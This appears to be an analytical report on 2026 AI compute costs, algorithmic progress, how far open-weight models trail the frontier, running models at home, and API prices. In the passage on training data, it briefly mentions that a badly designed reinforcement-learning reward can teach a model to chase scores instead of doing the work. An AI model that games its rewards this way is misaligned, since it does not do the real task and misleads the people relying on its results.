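Other developers have also released or announced very large open models. Tunguz (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, with 975 billion. At four bits per parameter, they would need about 1,200 GB and 490 GB of memory. K2-Horizon performs strongly with 375 billion parameters, so a strong model does not always need this much memory. But the largest open models, though still free to download, are becoming harder for individuals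 to run.

### Memory prices and home hardware

The higher memory prices that made servers more expensive in 2026 are likely to raise the price of home hardware too. Gaming GPUs contain fast memory, so they cost more to produce when memory prices rise. The $2,500 price of an RTX 5090 was more than a year old by late 2026, and a buyer may well have to pay more. The cost of a home computer with 256 GB of ordinary memory is even more sensitive to memory prices, because memory makes up so much of it.

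Phones matter more for public access, since many users of hosted models own no other hardware. An old phone can still open a chatbot, so existing users would lose little if new phones became more expensive. But someone buying a first smartphone might have to pay more or wait longer, even if the chatbot is free.

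## Why does a given capability get cheaper while the frontier costs more?

The largest open models need bigger machines with each release, yet developers keep finding ways to match last year's performance with much less compute. Both trends come from better chips and algorithms, which let small developers reach an old level of performance for less money and let large developers reach a new one, usually by also spending more.

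### Access and performance effects

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out the theory in full, adapting an earlier argument about data. They define compute efficiency as the relationship between spending on training compute and the resulting model's performance. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Performance is therefore f_a(f_h(*i*)), so cheaper or faster chips, or better algorithms, raise the performance that a fixed investment buys.

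AI hardware and algorithms have both improved quickly. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget can achieve more. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each on a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. The mid-sized firm can afford the same capability later, and the individual later still. By then the large company has more capable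 models, because the same improvements also increased what its larger budget could achieve.

This changes if useful performance has a ceiling. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so improving accuracy further is now worth almost nothing. A voice-controlled device that recognises twenty commands gains little from a larger vocabulary. Once the leaders are near the ceiling, further efficiency gains barely help them, while everyone else keeps catching up.

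Different tasks will probably reach their ceilings at different times. Kimi K3 roughly matched the best closed models at command-line work but not on very hard academic questions. A ceiling on command-line work could explain the difference, but its developer, Moonshot AI, may also have put more effort into computer work. Where people use AI to compete with each other, as in trading or litigation, a slightly better model can remain valuable however good both models are. Leading developers can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage, for example by building their models into software people already use.

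### A $1 billion training run, two years later

To estimate how fast the access effect works, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in a simple way:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

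Here *k* measures how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models and found an average of 0.168. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

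At that rate, a capability that takes a $1 billion training run today would take one thirty-sixth as much compute in two years. The run would cost about $28 million if chip rents stayed constant, or about $56 million if they doubled.

A doubling of rents therefore sets developers back by less than five months, the time better algorithms take to halve the cost again. Between March and November 2026, B200 rents rose a little over fourfold, which would raise a cost of $28 million to about $120 million and take about ten months to offset. A developer with a long contract would lose less time, but a start-up that had to rent at short notice could have lost most of a year's progress.

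The same equation shows why the leader stays ahead. If the leader spends another $1 billion two years later, with the new algorithms, it gains about 0.6 points on the researchers' scale, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A follower that spends $28 million at that point only reaches the leader's old position, so it is still about 0.6 points behind.

Leading developers also increase their budgets. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year in this data, while better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. Larger training runs presumably account for most of the rest. A developer with a fixed budget would have fallen about a quarter of a point further behind each year, even with the full benefit of better algorithms.

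### How fast do algorithms really improve?

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold or fivefold a year with *k* from the first two generations of Llama, but twentyfold with *k* from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the twentyfold estimate, but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three estimates, the plausible range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

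Other methods give different answers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the first model to reach each capability level with the most efficient later models to match it, and finds that the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was about threefold a year, but it covered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

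A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for weak algorithms with huge amounts of compute, so later models could match them with far less. This is a good reason not to use 60-fold a year as the general rate of progress. But the saving is still real for someone trying to catch up, whatever its cause. The rate can be that high when the first model to reach a level was inefficient, and much lower when it was not.

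| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of the $1 billion run after two years | Cost if rents double | Time to make up the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $111 million | $222 million | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | $28 million | $56 million | 4.6 months |
| 16-fold | $3.9 million | $7.8 million | 3 months |
| 60-fold | $0.28 million | $0.56 million | 2 months |

Small developers may benefit less from this progress than large ones. Earlier research estimated that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period by training small models with and without them. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature added less than another tenfold, so the total for small training runs was under 100-fold.

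*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the missing progress to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM design that grows with scale (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but three-quarters of it in a run of 10^25.

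The follower with $28 million is probably large enough to benefit. At the March 2026 one-year rental rate of $2.35 an hour per H100, that budget buys about 1.7 × 10^25 operations if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A university group using four H100s for 18 days gets about 1/7,000 as much compute, so it should not expect its costs to fall sixfold a year.

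### What the same benchmark score costs to run

Most people never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them. That cost has also fallen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year.

The researchers collected token prices from April 2024 to October 2025, using archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. They used the cheapest provider for each model. They then multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on several benchmarks, which Epoch AI had recorded, to get the price of running the whole test. This is a better measure than the price per token, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes thousands of tokens before answering.

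The largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The main estimate excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score, because it would not have been a sensible purchase. With every model included, the estimated price fall was almost half as large.

A price can fall because sellers accept smaller profits, because chips get cheaper, or because algorithms improve. To reduce the influence of profits, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can host these, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running them. They then divided by the historical fall in the price of computing power. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithms. The method is imperfect because some hosting companies may sell below cost to win customers.

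Hardware had helped make a given capability cheaper, but in 2026 it began to push the cost up. If algorithms cut running costs threefold a year, they would have roughly halved them in the eight months from early March to early November. Ornn's B200 rent more than quadrupled over those months, so a company paying short-term rents would have spent about twice as much for the same performance. The H100's one-year contract rent rose less, by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Algorithms would have more than offset that increase, leaving the cost of the same performance about an eighth lower.

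Hosted token prices still fell, probably in part because large providers' long contracts, often at older rates, protected them from the increase.

The averages also hide large differences. The price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 31-fold a year for the models with the highest scores, but only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of tenfold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimates are lower because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, start from a later date and include many more models.

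New capabilities may get cheaper faster because their first versions are so inefficient. Developers can later train a small model to imitate the large one, or switch to a design that uses fewer parameters for each token. For software engineering, the data included only 21 prices from 19 models, too few to show that the price had fallen at all. Evidence of falling prices is therefore much stronger for exam questions than for agents' work.

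### What gets more expensive

Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The cost of training OpenAI's best model rose about 22-fold in three years, or 2.8-fold a year. But two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

Running the best models on hard tasks has also become more expensive. Although the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because developers kept testing larger models that reasoned for longer. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The researchers also cite Toby Ord, a philosopher who has analysed how using more compute per answer improves performance,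 and who writes that OpenAI's breakthrough on the ARC-AGI reasoning test reportedly cost $3,000 just to run the model.

The cost climbs steeply because performance tends to rise with the logarithm of the compute spent on an answer. If using ten times as many tokens raises a score by a certain amount, raising it by the same amount again takes a hundred times the original number. A developer who wants the best possible score can use so many tokens in a single test that the added cost cancels out several years of falling prices.

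Larger models cost more to use. Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd takes this as evidence that Mythos was about five times larger.

Long coding sessions cost even more, since Epoch AI estimates that the same chips can produce only a fortieth as many answers in them as they can for ordinary requests. If the cost of this work fell as fast as benchmark prices, an answer in a long session would take 19 to 28 months to become as cheap as an ordinary answer is today. AI should get rapidly cheaper for people who ask the same kinds of questions each year, though those who move from questions to long coding projects may pay more every year.

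### Smaller training runs than outsiders expected

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer. Anthropic's chief science officer reported this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Kaplan's explanation was that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress.

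Kaplan's comparisons show how much the later stages of training can contribute. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

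A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips reach 40% of their rated speed. That costs roughly $165 million at the one-year contract rate from March 2026, or $207 million at the late-November rate. A large company, a rich university or a government could pay that. That sum is only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

The best models may have needed more compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that a statement about "most" Claude models does not rule out larger training runs for Mythos and Fable. He guesses that the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $500 million at the March rate. Anthropic has delayed its next big pretraining run to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or $2.5 billion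 at that rate. These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit a pattern in which the largest runs keep growing while algorithms let smaller models get surprisingly close to the largest ones.

Nesov also suggests that some of the smaller models may have learned partly from larger ones. If so, a follower with $165 million and no large model to learn from could not reproduce them, even with the same algorithms.

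### What followers still lack

Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, as AI makes research more productive. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need large amounts of compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text that models write), according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's report on the essay. The final run is cheap partly because the company has already paid for thousands of experiments that showed how to do it.

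*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers supply ideas and use compute to test them, so progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a follower with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's compute progresses only 35% as fast. The exponents are rough, but the reasoning is sound, because researchers who can't test their ideas don't find out which ones work. A shortage of chips can therefore hold back a developer that could easily afford the final training run.

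Copying would be much cheaper than repeating the experiments, and the leaders try to prevent it. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy was still strong in late 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers."

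If secrecy kept a follower's algorithms one year behind, then after two years it would have only one sixfold improvement instead of two, and the $1 billion run would cost $167 million instead of $28 million. That lag would raise the cost as much as a sixfold increase in chip rents, which is more than even the B200's increase in 2026.

Secrets do leak, however, when researchers change employers, and other teams discover the same methods independently. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute, which is one of the puzzles that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to explain. Open-weight releases also reveal a lot. For example, anyone can study and copy the design of the layers that let Kimi K3 handle long texts with less memory.

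Training data and practice tasks are harder to copy, since open-weight releases normally don't explain how the data was put together. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks its models practise on, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the work. A company trying to catch up needs skilled people and time to build such environments, as well as chips.

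People who only want to use a model don't need any of these secrets. If a provider finds a way to run the same model with half the compute, its customers benefit as long as it lowers its prices or raises its usage limits.

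## How long does frontier performance take to reach open models and home computers?

A new AI capability usually reaches the public first through a hosted model. In 2026, open-weight models matched the test scores of closed ones after two to eight months, depending on the model and the test. Models small enough to run on a gaming GPU took longer, perhaps ten months as of early 2026. Both probably take longer to become as useful as closed models for real work.

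### Months and points

Researchers measure access lag as the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

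By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest one that users experience. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag across every day in a period.

A lag of about three months can correspond to different gaps in points. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 31 points and 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 14 points below Kimi and another 84 days behind. The first gap was larger in points, probably because closed models improved faster in the autumn than in the summer.

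The lag in months matters to someone waiting for a particular capability, while the gap in points matters more to someone choosing between an open and a hosted model today. A strong new closed model immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the lag in months. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, then about a week old, had already scored 60.

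The measured lag also depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post from June, replaced Artificial Analysis scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a chart of the lag. The curve changed noticeably and no longer showed the lag narrowing suddenly at the end.

### How the lag changed through 2026

Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points. The second period is short and includes only a few major releases, so the extra month is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

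The four-month figure also depends on a generous definition of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag rose to six months.

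Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. Under the strict rule, it had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro. Under the generous rule, the gap of about two points with Gemini 3 Pro may be too small to count.

The 8-point gap in ECI scores fits the six-month figure better. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress.

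Government testers have also found longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found this June model about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

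Two Epoch AI tests from the autumn gave similar results. In one, models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months. The other is a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached in the spring.

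| Date (2026) | Open model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall capability | About 8 months |
| June | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | About 6 months |
| June | GLM-5.2 | AISI, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 95 days |
| September | Best open models | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
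| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release |
| December | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis index | 175 days at release |

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro cut the lag on a general index to two or three months. The specialised tests from the autumn show no similar improvement, though they mostly cover other models.

### Are open models better at tests than at work?

Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Closed developers can do this too, so it makes the lag look shorter only if open developers do it more. Epoch AI thinks that is plausible, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

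In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by more on a private benchmark than on a public one. On the public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, GPT-5.5 81% and Opus 4.8 87%. On CAISI's private benchmark, PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how well the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, GPT-5.5 78% and Opus 4.8 61%. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

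CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two other tests, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the low score. PortBench may be a harder test. Strong models get similarly high scores on an easy test, which hides differences that a harder one reveals.

*How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public ones and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on only about 110 data points, but the real lag is probably several months longer than public scores indicate.

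### When should the clock start?

Closed developers often finish a model long before they release it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. It also considers the case in which Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

Counting from that date would lengthen the lag. Ergo's weights came out 175 days after Fable 5, whose score it matched, so the full delay would be about nine and a half months. The comparison is a little unfair, because Amazon also spent time preparing Ergo for release. The figures also omit closed models that their developers keep private.

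The release date is usually the better starting point for measuring delays in public access. Before June, only a small group could use Fable 5, so developers of open models were not responsible for that part of the wait. The earlier date is more useful for measuring how far the public is behind the laboratories.

### Long tasks widen the gap

AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cybersecurity tasks, which put it four months behind. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and was seven months behind.

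Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it completes a 32-step task in 52% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task in 19% of attempts. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker, but a short test can still make two models look closer in reliability than they are on long tasks.

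Kimi K3's measured lag depends heavily on the task. Cloutier and colleagues combined tests of programming, web research and computer use, and Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5. By that measure, it had caught up in about seven weeks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

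In a separate test of writing software exploits, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Cybersecurity may be an unusually weak area for Kimi K3, so it may not have been as far behind in office work or ordinary programming.

Despite the scores, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis preferred Fable 5 for their own work. They attribute this partly to the tools Anthropic has built around its models, such as Claude Code. A person who downloads an open model has to find or build equivalent software, a disadvantage that benchmarks don't measure when they give every model the same tools.

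*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards for human staff. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart add that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those.

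In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, and none met the standard for employees. Most of this work has no access lag to measure yet, because no closed model can do it without help.

### Chips, copying and published research

The leaders spend far more on compute than the developers of open models, so a lag of a few months is surprisingly short. Cloutier and colleagues explain it as a cycle in which one company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. Open models took about eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and less than five to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of agents.

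They conclude from only three eras that the catch-up time halves with each era. They also measure the time taken to match an era's first model, although the leading models keep improving. The catch-up time can therefore halve while Epoch AI's lag, which compares open models with a moving frontier, stays at three or four months.

In **distillation**, a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Collecting the answers is cheap by industry standards. At GPT-5.5's May price of about $30 per million output tokens, a billion output tokens would cost about $30,000, plus the charge for input. The developer still has to pay for training its own model, but it avoids much of the experimentation that produced the stronger one.

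Nobody outside the companies knows how much they rely on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor cybersecurity results support the accusation. They might support it if a copied model is weakest where the original refuses to answer. But Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 less on cybersecurity, which would produce the same results without copying.

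**Published research** helps followers even when they can't access a rival's model. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on letting models reason for longer, which is the idea behind o1. That work may have helped DeepSeek catch up with o1 so quickly.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a rough idea of how much compute these shortcuts save. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026, slightly below the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored almost six months earlier. Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train it, while GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, they would account for only about a 2.3-fold saving over that period. Distillation could explain some of the rest, as could inefficient training of GPT-5, the small difference in scores,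 or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

Z.ai's latest model is another sign that developers behind the frontier can improve their models without an enormous new training run. GLM-5.3 came out in August, two months after GLM-5.2, and uses the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text. Post-training also needs chips, sometimes a great many, but Z.ai did not have to repeat the initial training.

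Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot AI, which had to suspend subscriptions in July for lack of capacity. Yet Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its compute, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more chips. It still suggests that once a developer has enough chips to train a large model, skill, priorities and access to other companies' methods matter at least as much as chips.

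More compute would probably still shorten the lag somewhat by letting followers run more experiments. Followers also depend indirectly on the leaders' compute, because if the leaders trained fewer models, followers would have less to copy. A shorter lag would then be a sign of slower progress at the frontier.

### The second wait, for a home computer

Kimi K3 is free to download, but households can't run it because its weights take up nearly fifty times the memory of the best gaming GPU. The licence is not an obstacle for them. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, but internal use is exempt from that condition.

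Home users have to wait for someone to fit capability similar to a frontier model's into a much smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this wait at 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark, for models that run on a single gaming GPU such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

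A rough update using Epoch AI's ECI data from May 2026 puts the lag at about ten months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February, scored 144.9, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025. Flash is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, a size that fits on such a GPU at four bits per parameter. Its true score could be anywhere from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from three to 14 months. The downloadable version may also perform slightly differently from the hosted one.

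At that time, the largest open models performed only slightly better than those people could run at home. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, scored only about three points higher than Qwen 3.5 Flash, a gap equal to roughly three months of frontier progress. Both were much further behind the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6.

The lags for open models and home computers could now diverge. The best open model of July 2023, Meta's Llama 2, had 70 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 had forty times as many three years later. The memory of gaming GPUs grew far less over that time. If open developers keep up with the frontier by building ever larger models, the lag will stay short for anyone who can rent a server but grow for home users. Better training of small models tends to shorten the lag for home users, and we would need comparable scores for home-sized models since Kimi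 K3 to tell which effect is stronger.

### When could a home computer match today's frontier?

If the lags measured in 2026 persist, then between January and July 2027 open models will match the scores of Fable 5.2, which was released in November. This assumes that companies such as Moonshot AI keep publishing their best weights, which they could stop doing at any time.

Forecasts for home computers are less certain. Osman, a speaker at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a GPU with 32 GB of memory within roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 itself would not fit, so the forecast is about a future, more efficient model (AI Engineer, 2026). Osman also expected local models to remain behind the frontier.

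Osman called the estimate of late 2027 conservative, and Epoch AI's measured lag of 6 to 12 months for home-sized models supports that. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. With Epoch AI's lag, a home-sized model would reach that level between June and December 2026, about a year before Osman's date. But if benchmark tuning makes the real lag twice as long as the measured one, the end of 2027 looks about right.

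ECI scores give another estimate of the date. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 166, about 21 points more than Qwen 3.5 Flash scored in February. If home-sized models improve by 14 points a year, the frontier's rate since late 2024, one would reach 166 around the end of August 2027. At 10 points a year, one would reach it in April 2028, and at 20 points, in March 2027. A rate of 20 points a year is possible, since the best closed models gained nearly ten points between April and October 2026. But part of that gain may have come from larger models, which home users can't run.

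These dates assume that small models can keep improving without running out of capacity to store knowledge. A small model might reach 166 through better reasoning and still be worse than Fable 5.1 at recalling facts, though web search would help. The dates also assume a 32 GB GPU, which most people don't own. On a 16 GB laptop, the operating system and other programs share the memory with the model, so a developer would have to fit the same capability into less than half the space.

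## What do users of the leading models pay, and how is their use limited?

A chip shortage can leave users of hosted models with higher prices, tighter usage limits or weaker models. Token prices fell during 2026 even though chip rental prices rose, but in the spring some subscribers got less use for the same monthly fee.

### Prices in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their most capable widely available models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output tokens cost $40. OpenAI lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company charged $10 and $50 for the previous version. Google charges half as much for Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, although the price of both doubled on 1 December, when Google Cloud ended a promotion that gave customers back half of what they spent on these models.

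| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The Opus 5.5 price comes from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, and the Luna price comes from an OpenAI price list from earlier in the autumn. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in January 2027, when another Google promotion ends.

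Open-weight models are not always cheap. Moonshot AI charges more for Kimi K3 than OpenAI does for Sol. DeepSeek is much cheaper. In late May it cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. Cached text then cost about $0.004 per million tokens, a fiftieth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. An unnamed industry insider in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) thought DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity used.

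The average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. At list prices, such a request costs 8 cents with Fable 5.2 or Astra, 2 cents with Sol and a tenth of a cent with Luna.

The price also depends on how long the customer can wait. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in a batch that OpenAI can process later, $40 at normal speed, $80 in fast mode and $120 in "Ultrafast" mode. The Ultrafast price will rise to $240 in March 2027. Some of the difference is due to the higher cost of producing faster answers. But the higher prices also ration busy chips by giving customers a reason to leave them free for more urgent requests.

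### How prices have changed since 2023

The price of OpenAI's main model fell steeply after 2023 and then rose again. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4. GPT-4o later cost $10 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI API Pricing*. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that OpenAI charged $14 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI then charged about $30 for GPT-5.5 the following spring and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September, before cutting the price to $40 in November.

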